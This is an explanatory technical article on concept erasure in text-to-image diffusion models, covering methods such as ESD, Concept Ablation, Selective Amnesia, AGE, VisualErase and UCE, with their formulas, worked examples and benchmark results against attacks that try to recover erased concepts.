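# Removing learned behaviours from generative models by editing weights, adapters or internal state

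## How image generators work and what removing a behaviour means

Concept erasure changes a trained generative model so that it no longer produces one chosen concept, such as a person's face, an artist's style, an object or nudity. In this field, a concept is anything a user can ask a model to depict, and the one to be removed is called the target. Most of the research concerns text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Much of it uses Stable Diffusion, a family of these models whose weights (the stored numbers that determine a network's behaviour) anyone can download.

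Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws a recognisable Bill Clinton when a prompt names him. A developer who wanted to stop this could train the model again, but Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) say in *MACE* that this would take more than 150,000 hours on A100 processors. They instead edited the finished model to remove Clinton and 99 other celebrities. An automatic face recogniser identified the right person in 96.48% of the model's pictures of those hundred people before the edit and 4.31% afterwards. Recognition also fell, from 93.88% to 84.56%, for a hundred other celebrities whom they wanted to keep. Bill Murray, who shares a first name with Clinton, was one of the harder ones to preserve.

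Developers want such edits for several reasons, including to protect portrait rights and copyright and to prevent sexual images of real people. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined image-editing apps on Hugging Face, the dominant host of openly available AI models. They tested the nine models behind the apps that the site ranked highest by "relevance" on 25 June 2026, giving each an AI-generated photograph of a person and asking in one plain sentence for the same person topless. Seven produced the image. In a wider audit of the site's most-liked apps, only 3% had code that checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Such filters are a weak remedy anyway because, as Lu and colleagues point out, users who hold the source code can easily bypass them, which is why there is interest in changing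 the model itself.

Which concept to remove depends on the harm. Bouchaud and Semenzin also ran decoy apps for a week, which logged requests and returned an error message. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, but only 3.6% concerned recognisable individuals. Erasing famous names would therefore prevent little of this kind of abuse, and a developer worried about it would have to target nudity. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images. The ban is due to start on 2 December, subject to formal adoption by the Council.

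### From a prompt to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, which saves computation by working on a compressed version of the image. An encoder network shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network turns a latent back into a picture. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.

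Training starts from the latent z of a real image. The training program picks a random time step t, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε

The coefficients α_t and σ_t set the proportions, with more noise at higher t. A third network, the denoiser, takes in the noisy latent, the time step and the caption, and outputs an estimate of ε. This output is the noise prediction, and training adjusts the weights to shrink its squared distance from the true noise. Generation then runs the process backwards:

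1. A text encoder, usually the text half of CLIP (a pair of networks that place images and their captions close together in one vector space), converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token, that is, each word or piece of a word.
2. The program draws a latent that is pure random noise.
3. The denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats. Fifty steps is a common setting.
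4. The decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

Most erasure methods act on the noise prediction because each prediction amounts to a guess at the finished picture. Rearranging the mixing formula gives the clean latent that a prediction e implies, (z_t − σ_t e)/α_t. Changing the prediction for "Bill Clinton" therefore changes the picture that the steps move towards. Lu and colleagues observe that the early steps of a portrait produce a vague outline that could still become anyone, and that identity settles only later. Edits that alter those early steps tend to damage portraits of other people who share the target's name.

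### Guidance and cross-attention

At each step the program normally runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference. The technique is classifier-free guidance, and Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give it in this form (with other symbols):

e = e_uncond + w(e_cond − e_uncond)

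Here e_cond is the noise prediction with the prompt, e_uncond is the prediction without it, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the formula returns e_cond. At w = 7.5, it multiplies the prompt's contribution by 7.5. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this value for its test images. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) writes the formula as (1 + w)e_cond − w e_uncond, so a scale of 6.5 in its notation equals 7.5 here.

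If an edit makes e_cond equal to e_uncond for every prompt naming the target, the bracket in the formula is zero and the name has no effect at any guidance scale. Such an edit can still be shallow, because the denoiser may remain able to draw the face without the name. Xiang and colleagues train both predictions for this reason, arguing that supervising only the prompted one places no explicit constraint on generation without text.

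Inside the denoiser, the prompt acts through cross-attention layers. Write c for the vector of one token. Each layer has two matrices that apply to the text, and it uses them to compute a key and a value:

k = W_k c,  v = W_v c

The layer computes a query vector q from the image features at each location in the latent. It takes the dot product of q with every token's key, divides by the square root of the vectors' number of dimensions, and applies a softmax to get positive weights that add up to one. The layer then uses these weights to average the tokens' values and passes the result to that location. Roughly, keys determine where in the picture a word has its effect, and values determine what it contributes there. W_k and W_v are a natural place to edit because they are small relative to the whole model and act directly on the text input. If both matrices produce the same keys and values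 for "Bill Clinton" as they used to produce for "a man", the picture should show an arbitrary man. "A man" is then the anchor, the concept the model should produce in place of the target.

A word's meaning spreads beyond its own vector. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the text encoder computes each vector from the surrounding prompt, so in "a nude woman in a forest" the vectors for "woman" and "forest" also carry some of the meaning of "nude". CLIP's encoder passes information only forwards, to later words, while the T5 encoder in some newer models passes it both ways. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. An edit that covers only the target's own word can therefore leave enough information in the other vectors for the model to generate the concept.

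### Weights, adapters and internal state

A developer can intervene in three ways. The first is to change the stored weights, either by fine-tuning (further training towards a new goal) or by a closed-form edit, which computes new matrices directly from a formula. The second is to leave the weights alone and attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The third is to alter the model's internal state as it generates: the latent, the activations inside the network, or the attention values. Kim and Qi instead group the literature into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and intervention at inference time (while the model is running), and they classify adapters by the technique that produced them.

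The usual adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W' = W + aBA

where B is a tall thin matrix, A is a short wide one, and a is a number that scales the change. The shared inner dimension of B and A is the rank r. A matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 entries. At rank 4, B has 768 × 4 = 3,072 entries and A has the same, so the adapter needs 6,144 numbers, about 1% of the original. W stays frozen during training, and B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training gives it one. Afterwards the owner can add the product into W, in which case generation takes no longer than before, or store it separately and switch it on and off. Hu and colleagues also note that subtracting BA from a merged matrix recovers the original W.

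Edited weights, including those with a merged adapter, are saved in the model file. Changing the internal state requires extra code, which anyone running the model on their own machine can delete. Adapters that switch on only for certain inputs must stay separate from the weights, and this adds time to every image. Farashah and colleagues put the slowdown at about 20% for GLoCE, a method of this type.

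### What an edit has to achieve

Removing a behaviour means stopping a model from producing a target while leaving its other behaviour unchanged, which Farashah and colleagues express in terms of probability. Let φ(y) equal 1 if an image y shows the target and 0 otherwise. An edited model's concept risk on a collection of prompts is the expected value of φ over its outputs, which is the chance that a prompt from the collection yields the target. The edit must bring that risk close to zero on prompts that used to produce the target, and the edited model must behave as the original did on unrelated prompts. Lu and colleagues divide the removal requirement into efficacy on the target phrase itself and generality across its synonyms. They call keeping the retained concepts intact specificity.

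These demands conflict because an aggressive edit also affects unrelated prompts, while a cautious one leaves gaps that an attacker can use. One variant that Lu and colleagues tried shows that an edit can score well on its target while badly damaging other outputs. They trained a separate adapter for each of the hundred celebrities and combined the adapters with a plain weighted sum. Recognition of the erased celebrities fell to 0.08%, far better than in their final method, but recognition of the retained ones fell to 32.16%.

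After removal, a model can pass every ordinary test and still produce the target when given a prompt optimised to elicit it. Later fine-tuning, even on unrelated images, can also bring the concept back, an effect called resurgence.

Erasure differs from deleting the influence of particular training examples, although many papers call both "unlearning". *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses "machine unlearning" only for deletion, which is needed, for instance, when a person invokes the right to be forgotten under European data protection law. Deletion aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on those examples. Achieving either goal does not guarantee the other. A developer could remove all influence of one photograph of Clinton and still have a model that draws him from the many others, or stop the model from drawing him while that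 photograph still affects how it draws suits and podiums.

### How researchers measure it

Five measures recur throughout the literature.

| Measure | What it computes | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy on the target | Share of images from ordinary target prompts in which an automatic classifier recognises the target | Low |
| Attack success rate | Share of test inputs, usually prompts built to defeat the edit, that still yield the target | Low |
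| CLIP score | Similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and for a text, often multiplied by 100 | High on retained concepts, low on the target |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Distance between two large sets of images, from the averages and spread of their features in a classifier network | Low |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Difference between two images in a network's features, fitted to human judgements of similarity | High on target prompts, low on others |

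Classifier accuracy and attack success rate can give very different results for the same model. Xiang and colleagues tested ESD, an early fine-tuning method, on Van Gogh's style. With ordinary prompts, their classifier detected the style in 76% of the original model's images and 2% of the edited model's. Under an attack that searches for adversarial prompts, the figure for the edited model was 32%.

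Both numbers depend on the classifier's accuracy. In celebrity tests, an image with no face counts as a success. Farashah and colleagues found that ESD produced a detectable face for only 66% to 74% of prompts for erased celebrities, so part of its good score came from pictures without a person. Nudity detectors are even less reliable. On the same set of images from the unedited version of FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, the attack success rate was 67.9% when measured with the detector NudeNet and 11.5% with the safety model LlavaGuard. Some of the images that NudeNet flagged after the edit showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. Comparing results between papers that use different detectors is therefore almost useless.

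To stop a method from winning on one demand alone, Lu and colleagues combine the two accuracies in a harmonic mean:

H = 2 / (1/(1 − Acc_e) + 1/Acc_s)

Acc_e is the recognition rate for erased celebrities, and Acc_s is the rate for retained ones. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. The unedited model scores 6.79 out of 100, the variant with the weighted sum scores 48.66, and the final method scores 89.78.

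CLIP scores need a baseline because they do not drop to zero when a concept disappears, and the scores of different erasure methods all fall within a few points. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 29.21 on Van Gogh before editing and 24.87 after AdaVD, an existing erasure method.

FID depends heavily on the set-up. Farashah and colleagues report 13.96 for their edited model on 5,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, but 46.50 with the same settings on 1,000 captions. A better (lower) FID also doesn't prove that an edit was harmless. When Lu and colleagues erased nudity, the edited model scored 13.42 and the original 14.04. They saw no consistent trend in FID after such edits and treat any value within a reasonable range as acceptable.

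LPIPS compares the pictures that the original and edited models make from the same prompt. For Van Gogh, Farashah and colleagues report 0.40 on prompts naming him and 0.18 on prompts naming other artists, and they summarise the result as the difference, 0.22. LPIPS measures only how much a picture changed, so a new composition that is still plainly in Van Gogh's style can score as well as one with no trace of it.

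## Fine-tuning a model away from a concept

Fine-tuning a model requires a training target. In ordinary training, the target is the noise the program mixed into a real picture. Erasure has no ready-made target, because no dataset shows what a model that should not draw Bill Clinton should draw when given his name. The best-known methods date from 2023 and differ mainly in the target they use. Later methods beat them, but researchers still use them as baselines and build on their losses.

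### Running the training backwards

The simplest method does without a replacement. Gradient ascent takes images of the target, adds noise to them in the usual way, and adjusts the weights to increase the training error instead of shrinking it:

maximise ‖ε − e(z_t)‖²

Here ε is the true noise and e(z_t) is the model's prediction. The method needs only pictures of the target, but the error has no upper limit, so the predictions keep growing. Every other picture deteriorates too, because the same weights produce it.

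Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured the damage on a model that generates celebrity faces without a prompt. They removed one training photograph at a time, then added noise to that photograph, had the model remove the noise, and scored the output's similarity to the original. Sixty steps of gradient ascent cut the similarity from 0.87 to 0.02 but raised FID from 30.3 to 334.3. Further training on the other photographs did no harm but left the similarity at 0.87. Their own loss combines the two methods and limits the gradient from the ascent part to about a tenth the size of the gradient from the other part. It reached a similarity of 0.36 with an FID of 25.1.

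Those experiments deleted training examples, but gradient ascent does no better at removing concepts. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, capped the error and penalised changes to the weights, but longer training still produced noisy images, and the model got worse at generating concepts close to the target. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, used gradient ascent to remove airplanes from a small image generator and got poor images of its other classes.

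### Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which avoids the runaway error by computing a finite training target from the original model's predictions. ESD needs the concept's name but no images.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces an image x, and P(c | x) the probability that x shows the target c. The edited model should produce x less often the more clearly it shows the target:

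P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^h

The number h sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c)P(c)/P(x). Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to x removes P(c), which does not depend on the image:

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − h(∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x))

For a noisy latent, each of these gradients equals the corresponding noise prediction multiplied by −1/σ_t. The factor cancels, which leaves the training target:

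e_new = e_uncond − h(e_target − e_uncond)

This method reverses the sign in the guidance formula. Training starts with two copies of the model, one of them frozen. At each step, the program uses the trainable copy to partly generate an image of the concept, stopping at a random point. It runs the frozen copy on the resulting latent, with and without the concept's name, and combines the two predictions using the reversed formula. It then adjusts the trainable copy to reduce the squared distance between that copy's prediction when given the name and the combined prediction. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, using one latent per step.

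Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one entry of the latent without the name and 0.5 with it. At h = 1, the training target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. Before the edit, guidance at w = 7.5 gave 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. After the edit, if the prediction without the name has not changed, it gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, so the name shifts the result by 2.25 away from the target concept instead of 2.25 towards it.

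ESD often produces portraits without a face, probably because its formula specifies a direction to avoid but no particular thing to draw. *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) found no face in 34.7% of ESD's images for prompts naming Brad Pitt, compared with 10.4% of the unedited model's.

The effect also depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it acts mainly on prompts that contain the concept's name, which suits artists' styles. ESD-u changes the denoiser's other layers, which shape the picture regardless of the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, other painters' styles also lost some of their features. They recommend it for objects and for nudity, which many prompts evoke without naming.

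In a test of style removal, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was by the same artist as five real works. The unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16). After the model was fine-tuned with ESD-x, its imitations averaged 1.12.

Objects were harder to erase. Across ten classes, each erased from its own copy of the model, ESD-u cut a classifier's average accuracy on the erased class from 78.2% to 12.6%, but average accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Results varied widely between classes. Erasing "church" mostly removed the crosses and left the buildings, so accuracy on that class only fell from 73.8% to 54.2%. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 75.8% to 49.4%.

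A larger h removes more of the target concept but also does more damage to other concepts. Raising h from 1 to 10 increased the share of nude images removed from 83% to 92%, and the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. I would not accept that much extra loss to remove nine percentage points more, and Gandikota and colleagues use h = 1 as their default.

ESD remains a standard baseline, for instance in *FlowErase-RL* (2026). *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss for flow-matching models, newer generators that predict a velocity (the direction from noise to image) instead of the noise. ESD's main weakness, according to *CRCE* (2025), is that it does not account for how the target relates to other concepts. The ESD loss has no term that protects those other concepts.

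### Training towards an anchor

Concept Ablation, the method that Kumari and colleagues proposed in place of gradient ascent, gives the model something definite to draw. To remove Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous cat, they chose "cat" as the anchor. ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts about cats, and the original model turned them into 1,000 pictures. Inserting "Grumpy" into each prompt gave the matching target prompts. Training then minimises

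‖e(z_t, anchor prompt) − e(z_t, target prompt)‖²

where z_t is a noisy version of one of the cat pictures. Only the second prediction receives updates, so the target moves towards the anchor and the anchor stays put. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", a second term continues ordinary training on the cat pictures with their original prompts. A variant replaces the anchor prediction with the true noise ε, which amounts to ordinary training on mislabelled pictures. It learned more slowly and did no better.

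The process takes about five minutes per concept. For eight prompts that made Stable Diffusion reproduce images from its training data, it reduced the share of near-copies from 60.1% to 0.3%.

Heng and Soh also train towards an anchor, but they add a restraint on the weights themselves. Selective Amnesia minimises

L_anchor + L_replay + λ Σ_i (F_i/2)(θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_anchor is the ordinary training error on anchor images labelled with the target's name. L_replay is the same error on pictures of retained concepts, which the original model generates, so the method needs none of the original training data. In the last term, θ*_i is the original value of weight i, and F_i is its Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the model's training objective with respect to that weight. When F_i is high, small changes to the weight have large effects, so the term penalises them more. This penalty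 comes from continual learning, where researchers use it to stop a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones.

The penalty and replay both help, although replay mattered more in the tests. On a small image generator, FID was 9.08 with the full loss, 19.3 with a much weaker penalty and 126 without replay.

When Selective Amnesia used "a middle aged man" as the anchor for Brad Pitt, only 5.8% of images had no face. Among images with a face, the detector's average probability for Pitt fell from 0.606 to 0.075. ESD-x removed slightly more of the likeness, reaching 0.020, but produced fewer usable portraits. Selective Amnesia was also less effective than ESD at removing nudity, and calculating F for diffusion models takes a lot of compute. It also slightly changed images of other celebrities with similar features.

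SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, restricts the edit to a subset of the weights. Fan and colleagues compute the gradient of the training error on target images, L_f, and select the weights where it is largest:

m_i = 1 if |∂L_f/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, otherwise 0

Only weights with m_i = 1 may change. Training then uses target images, on which it moves the prediction for the target towards the prediction for some other concept, and images of retained concepts, on which ordinary training continues:

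‖e(z_t, other concept) − e(z_t, target)‖² + α L_retain

Fan and colleagues reported that SalUn was nearly 100% successful at preventing harmful images. Later measurements by Xiang and colleagues support this figure. Their detector found no nudity in SalUn's images under ordinary prompts or under six attacks that alter the prompt or its vectors. However, SalUn's FID (lower is better) was 31.1, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model and 13.6 for ESD. SalUn limits which weights can change, but this evidently does not guarantee that the rest of the model's output stays intact.

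### Which anchor to choose

Kumari and colleagues tried both "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the cat family, as anchors for Grumpy Cat and found that either worked. Both are close to the target, though, so the test says little about more distant anchors. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared a much wider range. (Their "target concept" is what other papers call the anchor.)

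One study used 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments. Each edited model generated 500 images per concept, and the study measured how often a classifier's top five guesses included the right label. The drop in this rate for concept j after erasing concept i measures the effect of i on j. Together, these effects form a concept graph, in which each concept is a node and each effect is a weighted link.

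The graph is sparse, meaning that erasing one concept harms few others. With an empty prompt as the anchor, erasing "English springer" reduced correct images of that breed to zero and made the other dogs much worse, but left most vehicles, instruments and buildings unaffected. The exceptions were "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells) and "oboe", which got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, so concepts that a model has learned weakly seem to be the easiest to lose. Erasing one concept can also hurt a second more than erasing the second hurts the first.

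Bui and colleagues then erased the same concept from each group with seven different anchors. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the least, because the model kept drawing much the same thing. Unrelated anchors caused about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best anchors were closely related concepts that look different enough to count as something else, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck". These anchors preserved other concepts better than the general category did in all five groups. This makes sense because turning one spaniel into another requires a smaller change to the weights than turning it into nothing in particular.

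Choosing such anchors by hand is impractical for long lists, so their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for them during training. It solves

min over weights, max over anchors: ‖e_new(target) − e_old(anchor)‖² + λ‖e_new(anchor) − e_old(anchor)‖²

The search looks for an anchor that makes both terms large. Making the first term large rules out synonyms, whose predictions hardly differ from the target's, while making the second large picks out concepts that the edit is disturbing, which the graph suggests are close neighbours. The weight updates then make both terms small, pulling the target towards the anchor while restoring the anchor. In practice, the anchor is a weighted mixture of a few vocabulary entries.

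Bui and colleagues tested AGE by erasing five object classes at once and keeping five others. They averaged the results over four such splits. The table gives the share of images for which the classifier's top five predictions included the right class.

| Model | Erased classes (lower is better) | Retained classes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
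| ESD | 11.1% | 56.1% |
| Concept Ablation | 3.2% | 66.5% |
| MACE | 2.4% | 72.8% |
| AGE | 4.3% | 95.6% |

AGE leaves slightly more of the target than Concept Ablation or MACE does, but it preserves far more of everything else. On a stricter test that counts only the classifier's top prediction, AGE scores 73.6% on retained classes, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model and 47.4% for MACE. AGE is a little further behind the unedited model on this test, but its lead over MACE is larger.

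A closely related concept is not always an acceptable anchor. The concepts nearest to a celebrity are likely to be other celebrities, and a developer who wants to protect one person's likeness can hardly replace it with another's. An anonymous "middle aged man" is a safer anchor in that case, even if it reduces accuracy somewhat elsewhere.

Deleting a single image also requires choosing what the model should produce instead. ReTrack, the strongest method for this before *BEND* (2026), redirects the model away from a memorised picture, but on Stable Diffusion the replacement ended up nearly identical to that picture. BEND instead redirects the model to the average of the retained images.

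### Adding pictures of the target

After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from a model, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his work. They had trained on noisy images of the anchor, the concept meant to replace the target, and these cover only part of what the model can generate. Applying the same loss to noisy images of the target removed famous paintings as well, but worked slightly less well on specific characters and objects.

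Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, built on this idea with TICoE, which keeps ESD's loss but broadens the inputs. A language model writes varied descriptions of the target, and each training step uses a randomly weighted average of their text vectors. The latent comes from a generated picture of the target, and a small extra network, trained alongside the denoiser, combines its features at several scales.

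For "gun", ESD's success rate for the target was only 2% on ordinary prompts. Under an attack that searches for adversarial prompts, the rate was 20% for ESD and 2% for TICoE. TICoE's rate was 16% without its image component and 38% without the blended descriptions. Much of what the single word "gun" missed was therefore other wording for guns, and the images made a smaller difference.

Training with pictures also carries a risk, because a model that learns to avoid the shape of a gun may stop drawing similarly shaped objects. The unedited model drew a recognisable camera 92.54% of the time. That rate fell to 39.68% after Co-Erasing, an earlier method that uses images, and to 68.25% after ESD. After TICoE, it was 92.06%.

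VisualErase, the method of Xiang and colleagues, uses pictures to specify the replacement exactly. Image-editing models turn each picture of the target into a counterpart without it: a Van Gogh becomes a realistic scene with the same layout, Taylor Swift gets a stranger's face, and a nude figure gets clothes. Let z_t be the noisy latent of the original picture and z_ref the clean latent of its counterpart. Setting the clean latent that a prediction e implies, (z_t − σ_t e)/α_t, equal to z_ref gives the prediction that leads to the counterpart:

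e_redirect = (z_t − α_t z_ref)/σ_t

Training moves two predictions towards this value, one made with the picture's prompt and one with an empty prompt. A third term keeps the model's predictions on the counterparts close to those of a frozen copy. The training sets are small, with 100 source pictures and ten counterparts each for Van Gogh, and 50 pairs for Swift. The Van Gogh edit took 14.2 minutes on one H100 processor.

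Xiang and colleagues tested whether erased models can still generate the target without its name, using their text-free attack, TINA+. It works back from a picture of the target to a starting noise from which the model might regenerate the picture. For Van Gogh, TINA+ succeeded in 76% of cases on the unedited model, 72% after Concept Ablation, 60% after ESD and 0% after VisualErase. For Swift, it succeeded in 96% of cases after ESD and 6% after VisualErase.

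Their comparison of training losses shows that the paired pictures were not enough on their own, and that the decisive step was changing what the model draws without a prompt. When only the prompted prediction was trained on the pairs, TINA+ still succeeded 66% of the time. Training only the unprompted prediction reduced this to 2%, but FID rose to 25.3. With both predictions and the third term, TINA+ failed every time and FID was 14.7.

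This is strong evidence that the older edits mostly break the link between a name and an image. The evidence for VisualErase is narrower, because the same team designed both the attack and the defence and tested them only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some of VisualErase's nudity edits also produce a censor-like blur where there should be clothing.

How well the erasure holds also depends on which layers are trained. When Xiang and colleagues trained only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which closed-form edits usually rewrite, TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases. Training every attention layer reduced the rate to zero.

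## Computing new attention weights without training

Editing only the key and value matrices of cross-attention does not remove the target completely, but these matrices are the easiest part of the model to edit. The layer multiplies text vectors by them in the same way for every image and time step, so the edit only requires finding new matrices that give the target the anchor's old keys and values.

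Finding such matrices is a linear regression. The text vectors are the inputs, the desired keys or values are the outputs, and the entries of the matrix are the coefficients. Least squares, the usual way to fit a regression, has an exact solution, so a computer can calculate the new weights in seconds. The edited matrices are the same size as the old ones, so they don't slow the model down.

### From TIME to Unified Concept Editing

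Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this approach to change what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something open. To make roses blue by default, their method, TIME, takes two prompts, "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". It pairs the words that occur in both and discards the vector for "blue", because the text encoder has already spread that word's meaning to "roses". For each pair, let c be the vector from the first prompt and c* the one from the second. TIME sets v* = W_old c* and finds the matrix W that minimises

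Σ‖W c − v*‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

The first term moves the outputs for the plain prompt towards those for the blue one. The second penalises changes to the matrix, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, whose key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the denoiser's weights. Editing all of these matrices took about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

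The penalty is the same for every kind of change, so it doesn't protect any concept in particular. Over 104 test edits, the share of images showing the new attribute rose from 10.5% to 88.1% for the edited prompt, and from 12.3% to 69.0% for related prompts that should also change, such as "a puppy" after an edit to "a dog". However, on neighbouring prompts that should stay the same, such as "a cat", the share of images that kept their old look fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. FID improved slightly despite this damage. Edits also interfered with each other. When Orgad and colleagues made the model draw more female software developers, it drew more female CEOs too.

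Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, proposed for erasure and other edits, replaces the general penalty with a list of concepts to preserve. Write c for the vector of a target, a for its anchor and p for a preserved concept. The desired output for the target is v* = W_old a, and UCE minimises

Σ‖W c − v*‖² + Σ‖W p − W_old p‖²

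where the first sum runs over the targets and the second over the preserved concepts. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the solution:

W = (Σ v*cᵀ + Σ W_old p pᵀ)(Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

Each product in the first bracket is a matrix that links one input to its desired output: v*cᵀ turns c into a multiple of v*, and W_old p pᵀ turns p into a multiple of its old output. The second bracket contains only the inputs, and its inverse corrects for their lengths and any overlap between them. If the inputs were perpendicular unit vectors that spanned the whole space, this bracket would be the identity matrix and no correction would be needed.

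The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the space, so UCE adds the coordinate directions to the preserved list. If that list contains nothing else, UCE reduces to TIME.

UCE uses a general word such as "art" as the anchor for an artist's name, and the empty prompt as the anchor for nudity. Gandikota and colleagues also ran UCE on the ten object classes used to test ESD-u, without naming any concepts to preserve. Average accuracy was 2.6% on the erased class, about a fifth of ESD-u's figure, and 79.8% on the other nine, slightly above the unedited model's. Accuracy on "church", which ESD-u had barely removed, fell to 8.4%. UCE did less well than ESD-u on nudity, reducing detections by 49% compared with 64%.

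### A worked example

Suppose that text vectors have only two dimensions and that W_old is the identity matrix, so every vector starts out as its own output. Let the target be c = (1, 0), the anchor a = (0, 1) and the preserved concept p = (0.6, 0.8). Writing matrices row by row, UCE computes

W = [[0.36, 0.48], [1.48, 0.64]] × [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]⁻¹ = [[0, 0.75], [1, 0.25]]

This matrix sends the target exactly to the anchor's old output and leaves p's output unchanged, but the anchor's output moves to (0.75, 0.25). It must move because a = 1.25p − 0.75c, and a matrix's outputs for p and c determine its output for every combination of them. In a real model, an edit that turned Clinton into "a man" could change how the model draws "a man".

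Trying to fix this by adding the anchor to the preserved list gives W = [[0.18, 0.24], [0.82, 0.76]], which maps none of the three vectors to its intended output.

| Vector | Original output | With p preserved | With p and the anchor preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| Preserved concept p | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.30, 1.10) |
| Anchor | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.24, 0.76) |

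The target's new output still contains some of its old output, and the outputs for both preserved vectors change. A matrix that acts on two-dimensional vectors can meet only two independent requirements exactly. If a third conflicts with them, least squares spreads the error over all three.

### How many concepts one edit can hold

The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, which leaves much more room, but the same limit applies. To find where UCE fails, Gandikota and colleagues took a list of 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved all the others, then tested the edited models on ordinary COCO captions.

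| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | n/a |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With up to 100 erasures, the pictures still look normal and match their captions, although their LPIPS distance from the original model's pictures grows steadily. Somewhere between 100 and 500 erasures, the model breaks, even for captions unrelated to art.

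The collapse is more likely to come from the number of requirements that conflict with the old matrix than from the length of the list, since every edit in the table covers the same 1,000 names. W_old already satisfies 999 of the requirements when there is one target, but with 500 targets it conflicts with half of them, and those all specify much the same output, that of "art". The number of preserved artists also falls as the number of erased ones rises, so the test can't separate the effect of erasing more artists from that of preserving fewer. Preservation clearly matters, because even when erasing only ten artists, the team had to preserve about 500 others to leave artists on neither list nearly unchanged.

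### Finding inputs the edit missed

UCE edits the outputs for particular vectors, but other vectors may still produce the target's original output. In the worked example, the first edited matrix turns the input (−0.33, 1.33) into (1, 0), which was the target's output before the edit. Perhaps no ordinary word has such a vector, but an attacker who can search over inputs may find something close to it.

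RECE, which Gong, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, carries out this search itself. After a UCE edit, it looks for the vector x that minimises

Σ‖W x − W_old c‖² + λ‖x‖²

where the sum runs over the edited matrices. This is another least-squares problem, so it too has a direct solution. RECE then treats x as a new target, edits the matrices again and repeats the cycle.

Each round constrains the matrix further. If W must send both (1, 0) and (−0.33, 1.33) to the anchor, the only solution is [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. No input can now produce the target's old output, because the first component of every output is zero. But p also loses its first component and becomes (0, 1.4).

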